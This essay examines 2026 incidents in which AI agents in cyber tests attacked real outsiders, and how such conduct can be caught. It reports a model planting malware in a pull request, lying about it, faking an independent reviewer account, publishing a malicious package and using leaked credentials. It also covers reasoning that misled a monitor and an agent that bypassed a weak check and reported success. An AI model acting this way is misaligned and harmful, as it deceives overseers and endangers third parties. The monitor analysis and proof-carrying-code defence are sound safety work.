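In July 2026, people outside any experiment had to judge deliberately malicious code written by an AI, and at least one of them did not know that an AI had written it. Claude Mythos 5 produced the code during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that measures what the most capable models can do. In a separate test for Anthropic, the same model published a malicious package that 15 systems installed.

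Neither case is strictly sabotage, because the agents were trying to solve the exercises their operators had set, and those they targeted or harmed were outsiders. But the people who received the first agent's code faced much the same problem as a company whose own AI is sabotaging it. The contribution was useful but contained something harmful, and its author lied about it.

### Code offered to an open-source project

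AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to find protected data inside a simulated company network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people.

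Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

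That agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a software project whose name matched a keyword. It wrongly concluded that a machine in the exercise would install the project's next update, and spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project. Its pull request, a change proposed to the maintainer, contained a working bug fix and a hidden program for delivering malware. The program was designed to stay inactive during the project's automated tests, so those tests could not be expected to reveal it, just as ordinary tests did not reveal the xz backdoor. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised the project's other developers and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

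### What each layer noticed

AISI had no monitor built to watch these agents as they worked. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

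The agent set off the alert by using Tor to get round some of the restrictions on GitHub, which hosts the project. The alert had nothing to do with the code, and an agent that didn't need Tor would not have triggered it. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days.

A bystander noticed the malicious code itself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies him as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned publicly that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it and rewrote the request's history to remove the evidence. It also set up a second account, posing as a user of the software, to vouch for the code as a separate reviewer. The first account then publicly thanked the second for checking.

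Demir had first judged the code by reading it, but he told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion after reading the replies. To settle the matter, he ran the code in a sealed environment and used Claude to help evaluate it, which confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer also found the hidden program and closed the request for security reasons.

The second account shows that a favourable review is worth little when the code's author can create the reviewer. A company that has one AI check another's code has a milder version of this problem, because it must make sure the AI that wrote the code can't write or influence the review.

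The agent had created several malicious repositories, and GitHub also suspended an account belonging to it. The agent appealed. Some agents left accounts and messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

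### Three versions of the hidden code

Each time someone exposed the hidden code in the pull request, the agent replaced it, for three versions in total. This resembles an AI rewriting harmful code until a reviewer stops recognising it, but it is weak evidence about equivalent forms because nobody has shown that the three versions behaved the same. The agent may have changed what the code did as well as how it looked. The people reading the second and third versions had also just caught the author lying, a warning that a maintainer doesn't have when seeing one honest-looking change from a stranger.

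The test conditions also limit how far the results apply to AI systems in ordinary use. AISI had switched off filters that might have stopped the agent much earlier, and it had not told the agent to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. In some runs, AISI had mistakenly supplied the instructions for an easier exercise, which suggested that the agent could not succeed within the rules. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison calls the attacks entirely unsurprising given the open internet and the missing filters (Willison, 2026). AISI had chosen those conditions but was surprised by the extent and severity of the attacks.

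### A package that 15 systems installed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the other Mythos 5 case in much more detail. The model again had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up, which another organisation had built, gave it access.

The model reached the internet at about action 30 of a run that lasted 1,881 actions. It read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, Python's main package index. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. It spent most of the run getting an account and published the package at around action 1,400.

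Fifteen outside systems soon installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in sealed environments to check them. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. (Anthropic first reported about 90 minutes and corrected the figure on 10 September.) The assessment doesn't cover what alerted PyPI, but one of those companies probably reported the package.

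The run continued after the package was removed. One company's scanner had leaked its login details to the package, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

Demir's test had a similar weakness. According to the diagram that Willison reproduces from AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had access to the tester's sealed environment. Running suspicious code is a good way to find out what it does, but it also lets the code act, and malware can compromise a scanner that holds a live password even if the scanner correctly detects it. The test machine should therefore hold no passwords and have no route to anything valuable.

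### The search through 481 million transcripts

People outside Anthropic had dealt with the package before Anthropic knew about it. Anthropic went looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from a sealed test. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier monitoring had largely left out evaluations, especially those run on other organisations' systems. Automated reviewers had generally read only a sample of the transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did), and only after the fact.

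The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident there, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

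Those four incidents consist of seven runs, so about one transcript in 69 million recorded conduct this serious. Among the 9.2 million transcripts left after the first stage, the figure was about one in 1.3 million. No group of people could have read that many, so the result depends heavily on Claude's judgement.

Finding the four known incidents again is weak evidence that the search works. A search with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 6% of the time. The designers also knew what those four looked like. Because the first stage selects transcripts by features of their text, harmful transcripts without those features never reached Claude.

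### Which monitors would have stopped the incidents

Anthropic also ran its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. One was the Mythos 5 case. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, and broke into an outsider's system while looking for the target.

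Anthropic built the monitors that did best after discovering the incidents. They watch for a model that tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. When a monitor raises an alarm, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that these monitors catch this behaviour reliably, without giving a rate. In the PyPI case, such a monitor, if it worked as designed, would have ended the run at around action 30, more than 1,300 actions before the package appeared, without evaluating any code.

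An exact run-time monitor for internet access is possible because reaching the internet is an act that someone can list in advance. A ban on internet access would not have helped AISI, whose agents were allowed online. AISI would have needed a narrower rule about which sites the agents could reach or what they could do there, and it is now building network controls of that kind.

The cyber classifiers that come with Anthropic's public models would also have stopped all three incidents. Anthropic tried three versions, and each flagged the instructions themselves, within the first 7,000 tokens. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing what its operators had asked. Anthropic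 doesn't use the classifiers in such tests because they flag hacking even when it is authorised, so they would have stopped a legitimate attempt at the exercise too.

Two other monitors gave more varied results. Auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's programming tool that checks each proposed action and can refuse it. The offline monitor reads transcripts after the event, looking mainly for catastrophic sabotage but also for unusual recklessness. It uses one language model to read and a second stage to filter the alarms. Anthropic tried it with and without the models' stated reasoning, the text in which a model works out what to do next:

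| Incident | Auto mode | Offline monitor, with reasoning | Offline monitor, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Blocks 66% of actions | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | Blocks 55% | Flags about 50% during the attack | Not reported |
| Research model | Blocks 7% | Flags the incident | Flags nothing |

Auto mode did badly on the research model, probably because the model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block.

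All these results come from replaying known incidents, and Anthropic designed some of the monitors with those incidents in mind. The assessment also does not report how often the monitors would raise false alarms on ordinary work, which makes the catch rates hard to judge.

### Why the model's reasoning misled a monitor

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It treated the attack as part of a permitted exercise because the model had repeatedly written that the internet around it was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

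If the 1% applies to the entire run, it amounts to about 19 flagged actions. Anthropic still thinks the monitor would likely have missed the incident, perhaps because a few scattered flags are hard to tell from false alarms.

The monitor relied on the reasoning of the model it was checking, much as people accepted Jia Tan's account of the xz errors. A model's reasoning can vary while its actions stay the same, just as code can be rewritten without changing what it does, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning can reach different verdicts on identical behaviour.

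Removing the reasoning does not always help, however. With the research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noticed the harm it was causing and written about it. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged nothing, perhaps because the actions alone did not clearly show that anyone had been harmed. It may also have been luck that the model wrote about the harm at all. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model recognised a real company and backed off, the model backed off again in only 5.5% of the replays.

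A model's reasoning can be very informative when the model doesn't hide its plans. In AISI's case, a summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to delay the second account's comment by a few minutes so that the comment would seem independent. A monitor that read this during the run would have had good evidence of deception, regardless of how it judged the code.

A company could therefore run the offline monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. On these transcripts, that would have caught all three incidents. But it would also combine the false alarms of both runs, and it works only as long as models keep writing down what they are doing. Anthropic tries not to train models on their stated reasoning, because that might teach them to conceal it, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its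 training runs.

### What the agent believed

Mythos 5's reasoning was an honest mistake if it believed the internet was a simulation, and an excuse if it didn't. The monitor would have missed the incident either way, but the difference affects how far anyone can trust the model.

In July, Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the evidence, but something about the context kept it from doing so during the run.

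Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. When these signs were added just before the model committed to the malicious package, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model gave up that route completely only when Anthropic inserted an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

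These results suggest that the model was not acting on a sincere belief, but they do not establish deliberate deceit. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and regards the evidence from the model's internal workings as inconclusive. The model also kept going partly out of something like momentum. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns.

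AISI reached a similarly mixed view of its own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

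The problem persists in newer models. In Anthropic's own simulations of such exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model attacked more often than two of its predecessors. Models that conclude they are in a simulation are right in these tests, so the rates may overstate how often they would harm real people. But the same conclusion also appears in a model's reasoning when it is false, so a monitor can't rely on it to tell whether an attack is real.

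### What a catch is worth

The agent in AISI's test lost little when someone exposed its code, because it could try again. Suppose a monitor catches each version of some malicious code 90% of the time, independently of the others. It catches five versions in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an agent that can keep trying after being caught gets at least one of five versions through 41% of the time. If the first catch stops the agent, it succeeds only when its first version gets through, which happens 10% of the time.

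For a catch rate c and k free tries, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − cᵏ:

| Free tries | Monitor catches 90% | Monitor catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

A monitor that catches 90% of sabotage attempts is about as safe when the agent gets one try as a monitor that catches 99% is when the agent gets ten. Stopping the agent after the first catch may be much easier than cutting the monitor's miss rate to a tenth.

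The results are unlikely to be independent, though. Versions of the same code share a purpose and usually much of their behaviour, so a monitor may catch all of them or miss all of them, depending on whether it recognises that behaviour as harmful. In that extreme case, the risk from five tries is still 10%, the same as from one. As long as each version has a 90% chance of being caught, the risk for five tries is between 10% and 50%, however the results depend on each other. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers' results often changed after a routine edit, which suggests that the risk for such reviewers is well above the minimum.

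The catch rate may also change from one try to the next. Suppose reviewers have a 90% chance of catching the first try. If that catch makes them suspicious enough to catch 99% of later tries, the chance that at least one of five gets through is only about 14%. But each refusal can also teach the author what to change. If the catch rate instead falls by ten points each time, to 50% on the fifth try, the chance is 85%. In the AISI case, the reviewers' suspicion seems to have mattered more than what the author learned, but three exposures in a row are weak evidence about the catch rate, since a reviewer who caught only half of all versions would catch three in a row one time in eight.

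Whoever catches malicious code may not be able to stop the agent that wrote it. The maintainer could close the pull request, but the agent had other accounts and also sent malicious emails to the maintainer and another developer. AISI could stop the agent itself, and did so within an hour. A company monitoring its own AI can also stop it.

Anthropic's new blocking monitors end the task at the first alarm. Its auto mode instead refuses the action, tells the agent why and lets it continue, alerting the user only after three refusals in a row. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, which auto mode blocked again. If refusals were independent, auto mode would block three consecutive actions about 29% of the time at the 66% block rate for Mythos 5, so it would soon alert the user. At the research model's 7% rate, it would block all three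 about once in 2,900 times.

An AI has the most chances to test a monitor without consequences during training, because it can repeat a task many times and learn which versions of its code get past. When Anthropic used a similar blocking monitor in its training environments, it modified the monitor to avoid rewarding the model for evasion.

Repetition can also help the monitor. If the monitor stops the agent at the first alarm, an attack that takes many steps can finish only if every step goes undetected. A monitor that catches only 7% of harmful actions would stop a 50-step attack before it finished 97% of the time, if detections were independent across steps, although some of the harm might occur before the alarm.

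The same arithmetic applies to honest work. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and every flag ends the task, fewer than one honest run in 100 will get through 500 actions. For 90% of honest runs to complete 1,000 actions, the monitor can wrongly flag no more than about one action in 9,500.

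## Machine-checked proofs for 123 software libraries

A monitor that looks for harmful code will miss some versions of it, and an AI with enough tries may find one of those versions. A company can avoid this problem by making the author prove that the code obeys a stated rule, and rejecting any code without a valid proof. Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1990s, but the proofs took too much work for most projects until AI began to write them.

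### How proof-carrying code works

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), considers a computer that receives a program from a stranger and wants to run it safely at full speed. The receiver first publishes a safety policy. The policy lists the operations a program may perform and the conditions under which each is safe. It also sets out what the receiver guarantees when it starts the program and what must be true when the program returns. The rest happens in three stages:

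1. The author writes the program and marks each loop with an invariant, a statement that holds every time the program reaches that point. A simple procedure turns the marked program into one logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy. The author proves it and sends the proof with the code.
2. The receiver computes the formula again from the code that actually arrived, and checks that the proof proves that formula.
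3. The receiver runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks.

Suppose the policy allows a program to read only addresses 500 to 599, and the receiver guarantees that register r1 starts with a value from 500 to 590. The program is:

```
r2 := r1 + 4
r3 := value at address r2
return
```

The procedure works backwards. The second line is safe if 500 ≤ r2 ≤ 599, and the first line sets r2 to r1 + 4, so the verification condition is:

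for every r1, if 500 ≤ r1 ≤ 590, then 500 ≤ r1 + 4 ≤ 599.

The proof takes one step of arithmetic, which shows that r1 + 4 lies between 504 and 594. If someone changes the 4 to 40 in transit, the receiver computes a formula containing r1 + 40. That formula is false when r1 is 590, so it has no valid proof. Changing the 4 to 8 gives a true formula, and if the proof still passes the check, the altered program is also safe.

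Necula therefore sees no need for digital signatures, which depend on trusting a person. Even trusted people make mistakes, and some act maliciously, as Jia Tan did after gaining the right to publish xz releases.

Necula and Lee had already tried the method on packet filters in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Packet filters are small programs that select network messages inside the core of an operating system. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than ones built with three other methods because they needed no safety checks while running.

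### Why a new form gains nothing

Suppose a policy forbids reading address 630, and an AI writes a thousand forms of a program that reads it, some of which look innocent. Necula proved that if a program's formula is provable, the program never reads memory that the policy forbids. None of the thousand forms can therefore have a valid proof, so the checker rejects them all without having to recognise any of them.

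This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker decides whether a given proof is valid, not whether a program is safe. Checking a proof always takes finite time, but the checker rejects safe programs that come without one. It can therefore accept one of two equivalent forms and reject the other, but only if both obey the rule.

Repeated tries don't help the AI either, even without a penalty for failing. If the checker is correct, it catches every violation of the stated rule. False alarms also take less work to handle. When the checker refuses code, the author can look for a proof or write the code differently, and no engineer has to spend ten minutes investigating, because a refusal isn't an accusation.

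### What Claude proved in 2026

Finding proofs took the most work. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of C. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for every line of code.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense when a checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

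The researchers took libraries from the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz, for which developers had already written fuzz tests, so they did not have to work out what each library should do. Fuzz tests are short programs that pass generated data to a library to see whether anything crashes. An automatic process turned each test into a formal statement about all inputs instead of a sample. Claude then wrote proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, the small core of a proof-checking program, checked them.

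The resulting theorems cover 239 such test programs (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Each theorem shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the developers wrote into the code).

The proofs are about machine code for RISC-V processors, which avoids one of the difficulties with the summation example. C leaves overflow undefined, but the compiled machine code determines what will happen. A proof about machine code would also cover anything a malicious build script had added, as in the xz attack. But it doesn't apply to another build of the same library, and most servers don't use RISC-V.

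The theorems also don't cover functions that the fuzz-test programs never call, though they do cover every input to those programs, including bad inputs that a fuzzer might miss. Kokkonis and colleagues found that many projects' fuzzing set-ups were old or incomplete, and a proof based on such a set-up has the same gaps.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, so users of the old version don't benefit until they update.

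The AI reviewers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment often settled on a wrong explanation and stopped early. A proof attempt has an advantage here, because if an agent stops early, Rocq rejects its incomplete proof. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a similar experience with the Monad blockchain, where formal verification exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

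The project produced about 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years, and at its pace of 10,000 lines per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. But line count is a poor measure of achievement when a machine writes the proof. The seL4 proof also established much more, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires, while a library that never crashes may still return wrong answers.

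### Comparing a rewrite with a trusted original

Often nobody has written down what a program should do, but people trust an existing version. Equivalence checking tries to prove that two programs behave the same on every input, or to find an input on which they differ. If the programs have no loops and use numbers of fixed size, this is a satisfiability problem, in which a solver searches for input bits that make the outputs differ. Chip designers routinely use such checks on circuits.

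Translation validation checks each output of a program-rewriting tool, such as a compiler, against the program it came from. The alternative is to prove that the tool works for every program, as the developers of the CompCert compiler did. Nobody can prove this about a language model, so checking each rewrite is the more promising approach for AI. Cohen's theorem still applies, so a validator cannot decide every case. When it can't, a cautious company keeps the original program.

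The loop and the formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n show what such a check involves. A solver can't simply unroll the loop, because it may run billions of times, so the proof needs an invariant:

total = (i − 1) × i / 2, whenever the program is about to test whether i ≤ n.

At the start, i is 1 and total is 0, so the invariant holds. Each pass adds i to the total, which gives i × (i + 1) / 2, as the invariant requires for the next value of i. For positive n, the loop ends when i is n + 1, so the total is n × (n + 1) / 2. This short proof covers every positive n for which nothing overflows.

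To finish the proof for the formula as written, a validator must also show that n × (n + 1) fits in 32 bits. It can't, because the product is too large at n = 46,341. That input is a counterexample, and so is n = −2, where the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 1.

Suppose the programmer repairs the formula by returning 0 for negative n and computing the product in 64 bits. The two versions now agree for every n up to 65,535. Above that, the true total no longer fits in 32 bits, but on a machine where numbers wrap round, both versions wrap to the same wrong value. They differ on only one of the 4.3 billion inputs, n = 2,147,483,647, where the loop's counter wraps round before it can exceed n, so the loop never ends, while the formula returns an answer. A tester is very unlikely to try that number, but a proof can't be completed without dealing with it.

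A validator that follows the C standard would accept the repair without flagging this input. The standard leaves the loop's behaviour undefined above 65,535, and validators normally let a rewrite do anything where the original's behaviour is undefined, so the check gives no assurance about those inputs. A company that expects them must first decide what the original should do.

Theorem has built a workflow based on such proofs. An engineer writes a clear reference version of the code, and Theorem's system produces a faster version with a proof that the two behave identically (Huge Magazine, 2026). An AI that writes the fast version can't change the results, even by accident. But the fast version will also reproduce any harmful behavior in the reference version, so somebody has to judge the reference.

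### Harm that no stated property forbids

Necula's main example is a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The policy requires it to read only permitted memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would satisfy the policy. Necula leaves overflow out of the example. A warehouse program whose totals turn negative, or a backdoor like the one in xz, might also pass a no-crash proof.

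The obvious response is to prove more. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its data format. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went further in *AlphaProof Code*. Google DeepMind's agents produced 6.5 million lines of proof that the compiled code of the messaging software Signal has properties such as forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages. The result covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

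Nobody has defined what a company's payroll program must do as carefully as cryptographers have, over decades, for secure messaging systems. For such software, it may be more realistic to prove that the program never performs certain actions, such as opening a network connection. A run-time monitor could enforce the same rule, but trying to prove it would expose a violation before anyone depends on the program. Neither method would catch wrong payroll figures.

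### When an AI writes the specification

If an AI writes the code, the proof and the specification, it can prove the wrong property. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such failures in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. An encoder for post-quantum cryptography was correct for only one choice of parameters. In another case, code that derives secret keys passed every required proof despite a transposition error. An AI that intended sabotage could write a specification that its harmful code satisfies.

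One remedy is to have people approve the specification before the proving starts. In the Signal project, a person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted only proofs of the approved version. People therefore had to trust about 26,000 lines, including the description of the processor, instead of all 6.5 million. Those lines are 0.4% of the total but three times as long as the C code of seL4.

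A simple final theorem can further reduce how much people need to read. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how Claude agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, with 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The agents wrote specifications for the individual functions, but these don't appear in the final theorem, which is much simpler. If the specifications of two parts conflict, the final proof fails. An error that affects the final theorem would still pass, so people need to read that theorem carefully.

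Specifications can also come from outside the project. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how its researchers turn published standards into formal specifications and prove that the code matches them. An AI that writes the code doesn't control the standard, but someone still has to check that the formal specification matches it.

Where no standard exists, testing can help. In a separate part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matched a formal specification of how Python behaves. The team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and real Python. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases, according to OpenNET. This is good evidence against honest mistakes, but weaker evidence against a deliberate exception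 in the specification.

### What the proof takes for granted

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. *The Prover Is the Judge* also describes an agent that bypassed a weak check and reported success. A company can guard against this by running the checker on a machine that the agent cannot alter. It also needs to know which axioms (statements accepted without proof) the agent has used, since a false axiom can be used to prove anything. The xv6 project automatically lists the axioms its final theorem depends on.

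Many verification tools also rely on solvers, which are large programs that have bugs. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built verified checkers for the evidence that solvers produce. These checkers let the verification tool Verus check the code the researchers tested without relying on its usual solver, z3, being correct. An agent can't pass such a check by exploiting a bug in the solver. But the paper warns that agents can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software, and describes the specifications and the tools that enforce them as the weaker link.

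Kleppmann argues that sneaking an invalid proof past a checker is virtually impossible, because the checker is small and itself verified. This argument is strong, but it covers only the checker, and verified code also depends on other software. A programmer who fuzzed a verified version of zlib found a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the language it was written in, although the proofs were sound. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes the same pattern over a decade of cryptographic projects, in which bugs kept turning up in wrappers and other unverified parts while large verified parts stayed free of them. Cryspen therefore considers manual review and testing as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

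Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries assume a single-threaded program that contains all its libraries from the start and runs on a processor that works as described. The formal model leaves out dynamic linking, in which a program loads its libraries as it starts, and which the xz backdoor depended on. A larger model could include dynamic linking, but the proofs would be harder. No proof about software can rule out faulty hardware, though it is also hard for an AI to cause hardware faults by writing code.

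### Safe code without a proof

Claude could not prove every program it tried, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unproved ones. Some of these programs may be safe, but a company that insisted on proofs could not use them, which would be a serious problem if its business already depended on one.

New code is easier, because the AI writing it can look for a form that it can prove safe, as the separator theorem suggests. Requiring a proof may also improve the code, since category.xyz found that verification often made software simpler and sometimes faster. If nobody can prove an old program safe or replace it, the company can run it in a sealed environment with a run-time monitor and reserve proofs for the code that has access to customers' records.
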